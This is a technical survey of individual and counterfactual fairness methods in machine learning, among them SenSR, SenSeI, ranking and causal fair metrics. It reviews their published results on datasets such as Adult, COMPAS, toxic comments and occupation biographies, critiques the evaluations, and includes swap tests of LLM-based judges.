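*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) puts individual and group fairness under one definition by treating both as forms of stability. For individual fairness, the output changes gradually, and for group fairness, the acceptance rate stays the same when the mix of groups changes. The definition uses a chosen class of changes to the population and a chosen distance between distributions of predictions. A model is fair if no change in the class moves the distribution of its predictions by more than a set tolerance.

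For individual fairness, the "population" is a single person, and the allowed changes move that person by at most a distance t. Taturyan and colleagues prove that the original definition holds with constant L exactly when the prediction changes by at most L·t, for every person and every t. One direction follows from the definition. For the other, they take any two people, set t to the distance between them, and consider the change that moves the first person to the second.

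Each population must contain only one person, because comparing larger populations can miss changes to individual scores. Suppose changing two applicants' names swaps their scores, from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.9. The distribution of scores stays the same, so comparing whole populations would show no change. DIF avoids this problem differently, by comparing each person's output before and after the move.

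For group fairness, the allowed changes alter the share π of one group but keep the distribution within each group the same. If the model accepts 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, the overall acceptance rate is

0.8(1 − π) + 0.4π = 0.8 − 0.4π

The acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40% as π rises from 0 to 1. The largest change, 40 percentage points, equals the demographic parity gap, so the rate is constant only if that gap is zero. If the group shares change only among people with a positive label, requiring a constant rate gives equal opportunity, which means the model accepts the same share of qualified people in each group.

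Individual fairness limits how fast the prediction changes as a person's features change, and group fairness limits how fast the acceptance rate changes as the group shares change. This similarity does not make the two requirements compatible, because the changes differ. Increasing the share of women brings in more records with the typical hours and occupations of women in the data, whereas an adversary under a fair metric can change a person's gender without changing their hours. A model can therefore be stable under one change and not the other, like the college that admitted 25% of applicants from each school by different rules. Taturyan and colleagues' training method covers only group fairness, and they leave a method for individual fairness to future work.

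### Ranked lists

A search engine for job candidates returns a ranking, so each candidate's position depends on the other people in the list. *Individually Fair Ranking* (Bower, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) extends SenSeI to rankings, in a method called SenSTIR. The ranking model gives each candidate a score, then fills one position at a time by choosing at random, with higher scores more likely to be chosen. If two candidates score 1 and 0, the higher-scoring one comes top 73% of the time.

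The method needs a distance between whole lists. Bower and colleagues treat a list of ten candidates as a distribution with a tenth of its mass on each, and use the optimal transport distance under the fair metric. A list and its copy with every name swapped are then at distance zero. SenSTIR trains the model to rank accurately, minus ρ times the largest average change in scores that an adversary can cause by moving lists within the budget. (The update of λ in their printed algorithm has the opposite sign to SenSeI's, and would lower λ when the adversary exceeds its budget.)

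Taken literally, this penalty would apply even to a fair model, because listing the same ten candidates in a different order changes the score at each position but leaves the transport distance at zero. A gradient search that starts near the original list may seldom reorder them this way.

Bower and colleagues adapted the German credit data by drawing lists of ten people, about four of whom were creditworthy. They built the fair metric from age alone, then flipped everyone's recorded gender and compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is the same. SenSTIR reached 1 while keeping relatively high accuracy, whereas projecting out the age directions before ordinary training gave less stable rankings than ordinary training alone. SenSTIR may have succeeded because the regression used to predict age gave some weight to gender, which would make gender part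 of the sensitive direction.

At the same accuracy, SenSTIR also usually gave younger and older people fairer exposure in the rankings than a method that optimises group exposure directly. Bower and colleagues conclude that individual fairness can be enough for group fairness, but not the reverse. Their experiments support this for these datasets and this metric, but individual fairness does not ensure group fairness in general, because treating similar people similarly still allows large gaps between groups that the metric places far apart.

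## Measured effects on fairness and accuracy

Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on the task with positive and negative words and on the Adult income data. Yurochkin and Sun later compared it with SenSeI on toxic comments and short biographies, and added a SenSeI result for Adult. Each figure below is an average over ten runs with different random splits into training and test data.

### Scores for names

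The word classifier is a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It learns from words such as "smart" and "anxiety", and after ordinary training it classifies 95% of unseen words correctly. It can also score names. Yurochkin and colleagues gave it 49 names typical of white Americans and 45 typical of African Americans. They subtracted the logit for "negative" from the logit for "positive" for each name, then averaged the results within each group. The difference between the two averages, the race gap, is 7.01 after ordinary training. A difference in logits is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds of "positive" are about 1,100 times higher for a typical white name than for a typical African American one.

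They computed a gender gap from the same names. They also compared the scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" to check whether the effect extends beyond names.

| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Earlier method for debiasing embeddings | 94% | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Robust training with Euclidean distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
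| Projecting out the sensitive subspace | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions learned from baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from an expert's list | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

With learned directions, SenSR cuts the race gap to 0.30, which corresponds to odds about 1.35 times higher. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, no more than the reported error. Sinha and colleagues' approach, robust training with Euclidean distance, leaves more than half of the race gap, so most of SenSR's advantage comes from the fair metric.

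Projection uses the same 50 learned directions as SenSR but leaves a race gap of 1.00. Of the 94 test names, 62 are missing from the list of baby names, and their embeddings probably lie partly outside the subspace those directions span. A network trained on projected embeddings can still use the part outside. SenSR's adversary can also move in other directions, with a budget of 0.1, which discourages the network from using that part and may explain SenSR's smaller gap.

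The expert version has the smallest gaps for names, but its sensitive directions are the embeddings of the same 94 names used in the test. Its race gap of 0.11 therefore shows how well the method removes differences that the developer has listed, and is little evidence of how it handles names missing from the list. On the cuisine test, its gap of 1.11 ± 0.15 is almost five times that of the learned version. Robust training with Euclidean distance, which uses no information about names, does about as well (1.33 ± 0.18). Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting" and ask for datasets and procedures that can detect it. Their own check uses a single pair of sentences, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

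Because equal averages can hide differences between individual names, Yurochkin and colleagues also plotted each name's score, and under SenSR these were almost equal.

### Husbands, wives and income

On the Adult dataset, Yurochkin and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, about 9,000 people. To measure spouse consistency, they made two copies of each person's record, one listing the person as a husband and the other as a wife, and counted how often both copies got the same prediction. For gender and race consistency, they made four copies covering both genders and two racial categories, and counted how often all four got the same prediction.

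The table also gives accuracy gaps between men and women and between white and non-white people. For each income class, the gap is the difference in the share of people the model classifies correctly. Each figure in the table is the root mean square of the gaps for the two classes, in percentage points.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
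|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Switching between husband and wife changes the prediction for about 1,370 people in the test set after ordinary training and about 600 after SenSR. This 8.6-percentage-point improvement is far larger than the standard errors of 0.8 points for ordinary training and 1.2 for SenSR. SenSR also lowers balanced accuracy by four points.

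SenSeI scores only 1.1 points higher than SenSR on the spouse test, which is less than SenSR's standard error. It does worse than SenSR on gender and race consistency, and its balanced accuracy is 2.1 points lower. Its clearest gain is a smaller gender gap. The comparison is uneven because Yurochkin and Sun copied the SenSR figures from the earlier paper and gave SenSeI a budget of 0.01, ten times SenSR's.

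Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the model's output, and penalises the model when those predictions are accurate. Compared with ordinary training, it more than halves the gender gap but worsens both consistency scores, a decline that group statistics alone would not show.

### Why projection passes one test and fails the other

The gender and race columns both lie in the sensitive subspace, so projection removes them. The four copies of a person become identical before they reach the network, which guarantees 100% gender and race consistency.

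The husband and wife columns are not on the list of sensitive directions. They affect the subspace only through the direction that predicts gender from the other features. Suppose this direction has length 1, with a weight of −0.6 on "husband", 0.6 on "wife", and the rest spread over features such as occupation and hours. Changing a husband to a wife lowers one column by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the change has length √2, or about 1.41. Its dot product with the gender direction is 1.2, so projecting out that direction leaves a remainder of length √(2 − 1.2²), or about 0.75. This is more than half the original length, and the network can still use it.

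SenSR and projection use the same subspace, but SenSR must also suppress other information, because its spouse consistency is much higher. A network that completely ignores the subspace behaves exactly like some network trained on projected records, and an adversary that moves people only within the subspace can't raise its loss. If SenSR only removed reliance on the subspace, it could therefore settle on the same model as projection, with a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. Instead, its accuracy is four points lower than projection's and its spouse consistency is 6.6 points higher.

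Yurochkin and colleagues conclude that SenSR does much more than ignore the sensitive subspace, but they do not explain why. One possible cause is the budget for other directions, although the small step sizes on Adult limit how much it could contribute. Another is the very long search along the sensitive directions, which may make the network respond less to all features that correlate with gender.

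A model that predicts a low income for everybody has 100% consistency but 50% balanced accuracy. A fair comparison would therefore plot consistency against accuracy for several settings of each method. For the Adult dataset, the published table gives one setting per method.

The type of model also affects accuracy and fairness. In tests on Adult by Vargo and colleagues, gradient boosting without any fairness method was more accurate than SenSR and slightly more consistent on the spouse test, possibly because marital status has its own column, so a model can learn that married people earn more without distinguishing husbands from wives. Boosting was much less consistent than SenSR on gender and race. SenSR's advantage over boosted trees is therefore limited to attributes the developer listed as sensitive.

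The spouse test labels every person once as a husband and once as a wife, including people who have never married, and leaves the gender column unchanged. Some of the inconsistent predictions may therefore be for combinations of attributes that rarely occur in the population.

### Toxic comments

The toxicity task uses comments from a public competition. In the training data, many toxic comments mention groups such as Muslims or gay people, and an ordinary classifier learns to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. Yurochkin and Sun used BERT, a 2018 language model, to turn each comment into 768 numbers, and trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on them.

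The test replaced the identity word in a comment with each of the other 49 words on a list of 50, and counted the comment as consistent only if all 50 versions got the same prediction. In each run, the training methods had access to a random half of the list, so the test included words absent from training. SenSR and SenSeI used these 25 words to build a fair metric with 25 sensitive directions. Counterfactual logit pairing, the earlier method that penalises differences in logits, swapped the words at random.

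| Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency over 50 words | Standard deviation of the predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 62.1% ± 1.4 | 0.072 ± 0.002 |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% ± 4.4 | 0.043 ± 0.005 |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | 79.5% | 76.3% ± 4.8 | 0.032 ± 0.006 |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% ± 4.3 | 0.029 ± 0.005 |

The last column measures how much the probability of "toxic" varies across the 50 versions of a comment, averaged over comments.

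All three methods clearly improve on ordinary training, but they lose one to two points of balanced accuracy. The differences between them are harder to establish. SenSeI's consistency is one point higher than random pairing's, but the reported error on each figure is more than four points, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer SenSeI's worst-case search. SenSeI leads SenSR by 4.4 points, about the size of one reported error. Yurochkin and Sun do not say whether the errors are standard deviations of the runs or standard errors of the averages. If they are standard deviations, the errors of the averages are about a third as large, and SenSeI's lead over SenSR is probably real, but its lead over random pairing is still too small to distinguish from noise. SenSeI's figure in the last column is 0.014 lower than SenSR's, which also favours SenSeI.

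The budget was zero in this task, so the adversary could move comments only along the 25 sensitive directions. The results therefore support using a sensitive subspace but provide no evidence about the rest of the Wasserstein ball.

The 77% consistency score comes from a demanding test, because a comment passes only if all 50 versions receive the same prediction. If each of the 49 replacements had only a 0.5% chance of changing the prediction, independently of the others, about 22% of comments would still fail. Real replacements are not independent, since a comment close to the threshold may flip for many words at once, but a score over 50 versions is still not comparable with one over two or four.

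### Occupations from biographies

The last dataset contains 400,000 short biographies, and the task is to predict which of 28 occupations each person has. A recruiter could use such a model to find candidates. Yurochkin and Sun built the fair metric from pairs of biographies that differed in their pronouns, such as "He went to law school" and "She went to law school". In the test they also swapped titles such as "Mr" and replaced the person's name with one associated with another gender.

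Consistency rose from 94.2% with ordinary training to 97.7% with SenSeI, 97.6% with SenSR and 97.4% with counterfactual logit pairing, each with a reported error of 0.1 points. Balanced accuracy stayed between 84.1% and 84.3%, a difference within the error. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender can help a model avoid spurious correlations between gender and occupation. Ignoring it did not reduce accuracy here, probably because the rest of a biography is a far better guide to someone's job than the pronouns are.

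In the Adult dataset, the sensitive attributes carry a lot of information about the label. About 31% of the men earn at least $50,000, compared with 11% of the women. Any method that removes both gender and what correlates with it is therefore likely to lose some measured accuracy. Whether this is a real loss depends on how the model is used, because the recorded incomes may reflect unequal pay.

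### What happens to gaps between groups

The differences between groups shrank in all four tasks, although neither SenSR nor SenSeI is designed to reduce them directly. On the biographies, SenSeI reduced the gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions from 12.0 to 8.6 points, measured as a root mean square over occupations. In the toxicity task, the standard deviation of accuracy across the nine identity groups fell from 8.1 to 5.2 points.

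A bound by Dwork and colleagues may explain this. It limits an individually fair model's gap between two groups based on the transport distance between them. The bound also applies among people who share a true label, and so to the gaps reported here. A metric that ignores pronouns brings men's and women's biographies closer together, which lowers that limit, but differences in content, such as the subjects people studied, keep the groups apart. SenSR, SenSeI and counterfactual logit pairing all ended with gaps of 8.6 or 8.7 points on the biographies, so most of the remaining gap probably has little to do with pronouns.

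Benítez-Peña and colleagues expect individual fairness to reduce group disparities when these arise from inconsistent treatment of similar people, or when the groups occupy well-separated regions of the feature space. The bound by Dwork and colleagues, however, allows the largest gaps when groups are far apart. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also warn that individual fairness can perpetuate inequality when the features or the metric reflect past bias.

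The choice of sensitive directions also seems to affect how much each gap shrinks. The Adult metric includes a learned direction for gender but only the raw column for race. SenSR reduced the gender gap by 62% and the race gap by 38%. In *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021), Maity, Xue, Yurochkin and Sun applied SenSR to the COMPAS data on reoffending and found that it narrowed the gender gap in error rates substantially but the race gap only marginally.

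On Adult, the boosting method BuDRO is more accurate than SenSR and has similar consistency scores. But its group gaps are larger, at 11.4 points for gender and 7.2 for race, compared with 6.8 and 5.5 for SenSR.

### The same method with another metric

Mukherjee and colleagues trained SenSR on Adult again with a metric from EXPLORE, their method for learning from pairs of comparable and incomparable people. They tried it with and without the gender column as a classifier input.

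| SenSR trained with | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original metric | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| EXPLORE, with gender | 79.4% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| EXPLORE, without gender | 78.9% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 6.6 | 5.0 |

With the gender column included, the new metric raises spouse consistency by 3.2 points, about three times SenSeI's lead over SenSR on the same test, and slightly improves everything else. Unless two training methods use the same metric, a difference in their results can therefore be due more to the metrics than to the methods. The advantage on the spouse test disappears without the gender column, which is surprising because removing gender might seem safer. Mukherjee and colleagues do not explain this, but a classifier without the column may rely more on "husband" and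 "wife" to recover the missing information.

Most of these results come from the inventors of the methods. An exception is the rerun of SenSR on Adult in *iFlipper* (2022), which introduces a method that changes training labels until similar people mostly have the same one. In the rerun, SenSR reached a gender and race consistency of 99.0% and a spouse consistency of 94.5%, close to the original figures. But its plain accuracy was 83.6%, higher than the 78.7% for SenSR and 81.3% for ordinary training in the original experiment. The set-ups must differ in a way that affects accuracy. Class balance is a likely explanation, because training on equal numbers of high and low earners lowers plain accuracy when three quarters of the test set are low earners. The rerun confirms the gains in consistency, but the size of any loss of accuracy remains uncertain.

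### Audits that disagree

Swapping a word or a column is easy to understand, but it tests only the changes the auditor thought of. An automatic search can look for others, and its results depend on how it measures similarity.

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, compared several such audits on eight synthetic datasets. They merged pairs of real datasets to tie a protected variable to the label, so they knew which predictions depended on that variable. They measured how well each audit ranked the affected people above the others, using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. An audit based on the unfair map scored between 0.40 and 0.82. Their own audit trains a second network to predict the protected variable and flags people for whom both networks' outputs change in the same direction. Its best version with normalised gradients scored between 0.82 and 1.00.

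The unfair map in this comparison used a metric from a linear model, whereas the second network can capture curved patterns, which may account for much of the difference. Castiglione and colleagues designed both the best-scoring audit and the test data, so the size of the audit's advantage may not carry over to other data. But the unfair map's low scores show that an audit with a poor metric can flag the wrong people.

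A threshold that differs between networks can also distort fairness comparisons. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that perform several tasks at once, such as predicting a patient's death and length of stay from hospital records. Its fairness score compares pairs of predictions from different tasks and counts only the part of each difference that exceeds a threshold. Researchers often derive this threshold from distances in the network's own internal representation. A network that spreads its representations further apart then gets a more lenient threshold, even if its predictions are no more consistent.

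On MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, the average threshold ranged from 0.275 to 0.416 depending on the training method. A difference of 0.4 between two predictions would add 0.125 to the score under the strictest threshold and nothing under the most lenient. When Ding and colleagues ranked seven methods on a second hospital database, switching from each method's own threshold to one fixed threshold for all moved CATS from last place to first and GradNorm from sixth to third.

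The new ranking is uncertain because the three best methods scored 0.300, 0.307 and 0.307 with the fixed threshold, over only three runs, with standard deviations from 0.007 to 0.015. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that someone still has to choose the common threshold. Using the same threshold treats the methods equally, but it may not be the right threshold for the task.

Their experiments do not include SenSR or SenSeI. The consistency tests for those methods avoid the problem because they apply the same swaps to every model. The worst-case loss and the largest average change in output still have the problem if each model has its own metric. For example, worst-case loss under each model's own metric is not a fair way to rank the two versions of SenSR that Mukherjee and colleagues trained with EXPLORE against the original. On the biographies, Yurochkin and Sun adjusted BERT again for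 every split of the data, so the same budget of 0.1 may have allowed somewhat different changes in each run.

Audits that compare a person with their neighbours also depend on a threshold. *iFlipper* counts two people as similar if one is among the other's 20 nearest neighbours, or if the distance between them is below a cut-off, which is 3 for the Adult dataset and 7 for a credit dataset. It recommends choosing these values partly to keep the computation fast enough, so a consistency score based on such neighbours depends on a choice made partly for reasons unrelated to fairness.

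### Swap tests for language models

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the swap test to large language models, defining a model as fair if its output stays the same when only the sensitive attribute in the input changes. The paper argues that comparing pairs of inputs suits language models because their answers vary with context and chance, which makes group statistics hard to interpret.

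Chance can also affect the swap test for language models, which may change their answers even without a swap. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which tests language models that assess the work of call centre staff, therefore reports a baseline rate of changes next to the rate after a swap. The small networks in the SenSR and SenSeI experiments always give the same prediction for the same record, so any change must come from the swap.

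| Model | Judgements that change after a swap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 look equally unfair in the first column. But DeepSeek-R1 changes its judgements almost as often without the swap, so most of its rate may be noise. Claude 3.5 Haiku's changes are systematic. Instructions to consider fairness shifted the scores by about two to six points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

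Researchers have also begun to train language models for this kind of stability. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) argues that standard reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, do not enforce it, and neither does GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper proposes training objectives that do. These objectives require similar behaviour on the task instead of identical text, because two good answers to the same question can be worded differently. SenSR and SenSeI compare a few logits, which is easier. In their text experiments, they trained only a small network on top of BERT's output, so it is unclear how well they would work on a whole language model.

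*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) instead adjusts a model's internal activations. One of its tests flips a binary sensitive feature in tabular data, keeps every other feature fixed, and measures how much the predicted probability changes. The gender and race test on Adult works the same way. Both tests leave a person's occupation and working hours unchanged, even if these would have been different for someone of another gender.

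## Perturbations that follow cause and effect

Gender can affect how much education people get and how much employers pay them, but a swap test leaves out these effects. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore build the fair metric from a causal model, which describes how features affect one another. When their adversary changes a person's gender, it also changes the features that gender affects.

### Computing a twin

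A structural causal model has one equation for each feature. The equation computes the feature from its direct causes and a background variable, which stands for everything else that affects it. Ehyaei and colleagues give an example with gender G (1 for men and 0 for women), education E and income I, on an arbitrary scale:

E = G + U_E

I = G + 2E + U_I

The background variables U_E and U_I represent talent for education and for earning money, and they have the same distribution for men and women. In this invented example, being a man raises income by 3, of which 1 is a direct effect and 2 comes through education.

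A person's twin is the version of them with another value of the sensitive attribute and all its effects carried through. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe three steps for computing such counterfactuals. For a man with an education of 1 and an income of 1, they are:

1. Infer his background variables from his record. U_E is 1 − 1 = 0, and U_I is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2.
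2. Set G to 0.
3. Recompute the other features with the same background variables. E is 0 + 0 = 0, and I is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2.

The twin of (1, 1, 1) is therefore (0, 0, −2). If distance is the sum of the differences in education and income, they are 4 apart, which makes them very different people under an ordinary metric. A swap test would instead compare the man with (0, 1, 1), a woman who has his education and income. Under the model, she is more talented than he is in both respects, with U_E = 1 and U_I = −1, because she reached the same position without the advantages of being a man.

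Small changes in other features also affect the features that depend on them. If the man's talent for education rises by 0.05, his education rises to 1.05 and his income to 1.1, so the ordinary distance is 0.15. Without the causal link it would be 0.05. A developer who counts people as similar when they are less than 0.1 apart would therefore count the man as similar to his original self only if the developer ignored the causal link.

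Ehyaei and colleagues define a causally fair dissimilarity function as a distance with two properties. The distance between a person and any of their twins must be zero. The distance between a person and the version of them produced by adding a small amount to their non-sensitive features, and letting the effects carry through, must shrink towards zero as that amount does.

### Measuring distance between background variables

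Both properties hold if the distance compares people's background variables instead of their features and leaves out the sensitive attribute. In the example, the developer computes U_E = E − G and U_I = I − G − 2E for each person. The distance between two people is the absolute difference in their U_E values plus the absolute difference in their U_I values.

| Compared with the man (1, 1, 1) | Ordinary distance | U_E and U_I | Causal distance |
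|---|---|---|---|
| His twin, (0, 0, −2) | 4 | 0 and −2 | 0 |
| A woman with his education and income, (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 and −1 | 2 |
| The same man with slightly more talent, (1, 1.05, 1.1) | 0.15 | 0.05 and −2 | 0.05 |

Ehyaei and colleagues also prove the converse. If a distance has both properties and obeys the triangle inequality, it can depend only on the non-sensitive background variables. The distance between a person and their twin is zero, so both must be equally far from everyone else.

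The causal model determines who counts as a twin, but the developer still has to choose how to weigh background variables against each other. For example, the equations don't specify whether a unit of academic talent should count for as much as a unit of earning talent.

If the sensitive attribute has causes, the method removes the links from them and uses the attribute's recorded value in place of its background variable. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (2023) introduced this mixture of recorded and inferred values as the semi-latent space.

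When the causal equations are linear, the causal distance still has a sensitive direction, as the projection metrics do. Changing G by 1 and carrying the effects through moves the record by (1, 1, 3), so the distance for movement in that direction is zero. Fleisher's example of the two university applicants required a combined direction of this kind. On Adult, Yurochkin and colleagues made the gender column itself a sensitive direction, whereas here a change in that column alone gives a distance of 2.

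### Three scores for the same people

The choice between the two comparisons can reverse a judgement about which model is fair. The table shows three scores for each of the man, his twin, and the woman with his education and income.

| Score | Man | His twin | Woman with his record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Income, plus 3 for women | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Income − 3 × education | −2 | −2 | −2 |

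The first score does not use gender, so it passes the swap test, but it differs by 3 between twins. The second score equals income − 3 × gender plus a constant. It treats twins equally only because it uses gender as an input, which also makes it fail the swap test by 3 points. A developer who may not use gender in decisions is left with multiples of the third score. The third score passes both tests, but it equals U_I − U_E, so it penalises people for academic talent.

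Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and that members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, meaning that it makes the same prediction for a person and their twins. Including race isolates the part of a preference for red that comes from aggressive driving.

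Kusner and colleagues measured how much this requirement reduces accuracy on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and an admission test. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.873 with all features and 0.894 without race and sex. To make the predictions the same for twins, they subtracted the estimated effects of race and sex from grades and test scores and used only what was left. The error rose to 0.918, slightly higher than when they only removed race and sex.

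Treating twins alike also means compensating for every effect of the sensitive attribute, including effects on skills the job may need. In the example, the man has more education than his twin, and an employer may want that education whatever its cause. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) points out that a counterfactually fair model may still use features like education, as long as it uses them only to infer background variables. A developer who thinks some effects are legitimate needs a path-specific definition, which blocks only the effects along chosen causal links. In graduate admissions at Berkeley, for example, women applied more often to competitive departments. One path-specific analysis counts the effect of gender through the choice of department as fair and any direct effect as unfair.

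### The worst case over twins and shifts

Ehyaei and colleagues put the causal distance into a Wasserstein ball and keep the rule that the adversary cannot change labels. If the budget ε limits the average squared distance, the worst-case loss is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/n) Σ_i max over a and Δ of [ℓ_i(twin of i with attribute a, shifted by Δ) − λ‖Δ‖²] }

For each person, the adversary picks the attribute value a at no cost. It then adds Δ to the twin's non-sensitive background variables and pays for the size of that shift. (The published theorem squares λ instead of the distance in this case, which must be a misprint, because the special case that follows it has the square on the distance.)

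Many duality theorems assume that only identical records are at distance zero, but twins are at distance zero without being identical. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore replace each person's loss with the largest loss among their twins, which lets them drop the sensitive attribute. For the remaining background variables, only identical values are at distance zero, so a standard theorem applies.

Ehyaei and colleagues present this as filling a gap in the theory, but the proof by Zhang and colleagues already covers such distances. The standard theorem that Ehyaei and colleagues quote in their appendix also requires only that every record is at distance zero from itself. The new version is more useful for computation. If the sensitive attribute has two values, a program can compute both twins and keep the worse one, which avoids the local maxima where SenSR's gradient search can get stuck.

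For linear scores and linear causal models, the search is unnecessary, because the worst-case loss has a closed form. If ε limits the average distance (not squared), and L is the steepest slope of the loss, it is

average over people of the largest loss among their twins + ε · L · ‖w‖*

Here w contains the score's weights on the non-sensitive background variables after causal effects are carried through, and ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that measures distance. When distance is a sum of absolute differences, ‖w‖* is the largest absolute weight in w. The formula holds for absolute error and hinge loss, among others, provided that the sensitive attribute is bounded.

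In the example, income equals 3G + 2U_E + U_I, so w = (2, 1) and ‖w‖* = 2. Suppose the man is the only person in the data and the correct answer for him is 1. Suppose also that the loss is the absolute error and ε = 0.1. The income score is right for him but wrong by 3 for his twin, who keeps his label, so the score's worst-case loss is 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2. The score that adds 3 for women is right for both and has the same w, so its worst-case loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Training with this formula would strongly favour the second score.

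For curved causal models and losses, Ehyaei and colleagues approximate the worst-case loss when the budget is small. With a squared distance, their formula adds √ε times a typical slope to the average loss of the worst twins, and omits terms of about size ε. But it uses each person's steepest slope over all twins, even if the twin with that slope has a low loss. Suppose one twin has a loss of 3 and a slope of 1, and the other has a loss of 0 and a slope of 10. With a small budget, the adversary gains most by staying with the first twin, so the loss rises by about √ε, while the formula adds 10√ε. The result is therefore safer to read as an upper estimate.

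### When the equations come from data

In practice a developer has to estimate the causal model, and so the metric. Ehyaei and colleagues bound the resulting harm. They compare the worst-case loss of the trained model in the population with that of the best model of the same type. With a squared distance and n people, the difference is at most

(c₀ + c₁/√ε + c₃√log(2/α)) / √n + c₂ / (√ε · n^η)

with probability at least 1 − 2α. The last term comes from errors in the metric, which the theorem assumes shrink at least as fast as n^(−η). If η is 1/4, a developer needs 16 times as much data to halve this term.

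The constants are large. The constant c₁ is 96 times the steepest slope of the loss times the square of the largest distance between two people. If both the slope and the distance are 1 and ε is 0.01, the c₁ term alone is 960/√n. For 45,000 people, about the size of Adult, this is 4.5, which is too large to be informative for a loss between 0 and 1. The term falls below 1 only with more than 920,000 people. The theorem is useful mainly for showing which errors disappear with more data.

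It also makes the strong assumption that the estimated distances approach the true ones. More data will not bring them closer if the developer has drawn the causal graph incorrectly. *Causal Fair Metric* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, proposes learning the distance directly when the causal model is unknown. Nobody then has to write down equations, but someone still has to supply information about which people are close.

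### Results on three datasets

Ehyaei and colleagues trained logistic regressions on Adult, the COMPAS data on reoffending and a synthetic dataset, with 100 random seeds each. They first fitted a linear causal model to each of the two real datasets. In the Adult model, sex affects only education and weekly hours, and in the COMPAS model it affects the number of prior offences.

Their main measure is the unfair area, the share of people whose decision differs from that of some record within a given causal distance. At a distance of zero, this is the share of people who have a twin with a different decision. They compared their method with ordinary training, with adversarial training that ignores causes, and with a method by Ross and colleagues, which is designed to ensure that people can reverse a rejection by making small changes.

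| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Unfair area, distance 0.05 | Twins with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary training | 79% | 5% | 2% |
| Adult, adversarial training | 79% | 6% | 4% |
| Adult, Ross and colleagues | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Adult, causal method | 73% | 4% | 0% |
| COMPAS, ordinary training | 68% | 26% | 22% |
| COMPAS, adversarial training | 67% | 20% | 16% |
| COMPAS, Ross and colleagues | 67% | 33% | 30% |
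| COMPAS, causal method | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Synthetic, ordinary training | 69% | 40% | 38% |
| Synthetic, adversarial training | 67% | 20% | 19% |
| Synthetic, Ross and colleagues | 69% | 44% | 43% |
| Synthetic, causal method | 66% | 4% | 3% |

The average standard deviation is about three percentage points. On COMPAS and the synthetic data, the causal method reduces the unfair area by far more than this, and accuracy falls by only two or three points.

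The synthetic result is consistent with the equations, in which the log-odds of a positive label equal A + U₂. Here A is the sensitive attribute (0 or 1) and U₂ is a standard normal background variable. A model that has learned this rule gives twins different decisions whenever U₂ is between −1 and 0, as it is for 34% of people. The figure for ordinary training was close, at 38%.

The Adult result is much weaker. Accuracy falls by six points, while the unfair area falls only from 5% to 4%. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have an unfair area of zero, and it would have been more accurate than the causal method if three quarters of the people in the test data were low earners, as in Adult as a whole. The causal method also did slightly worse than ordinary training when only non-sensitive features could shift, with 4% of decisions changing instead of 3%. Ehyaei and colleagues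 suspect that a linear causal model fits Adult poorly.

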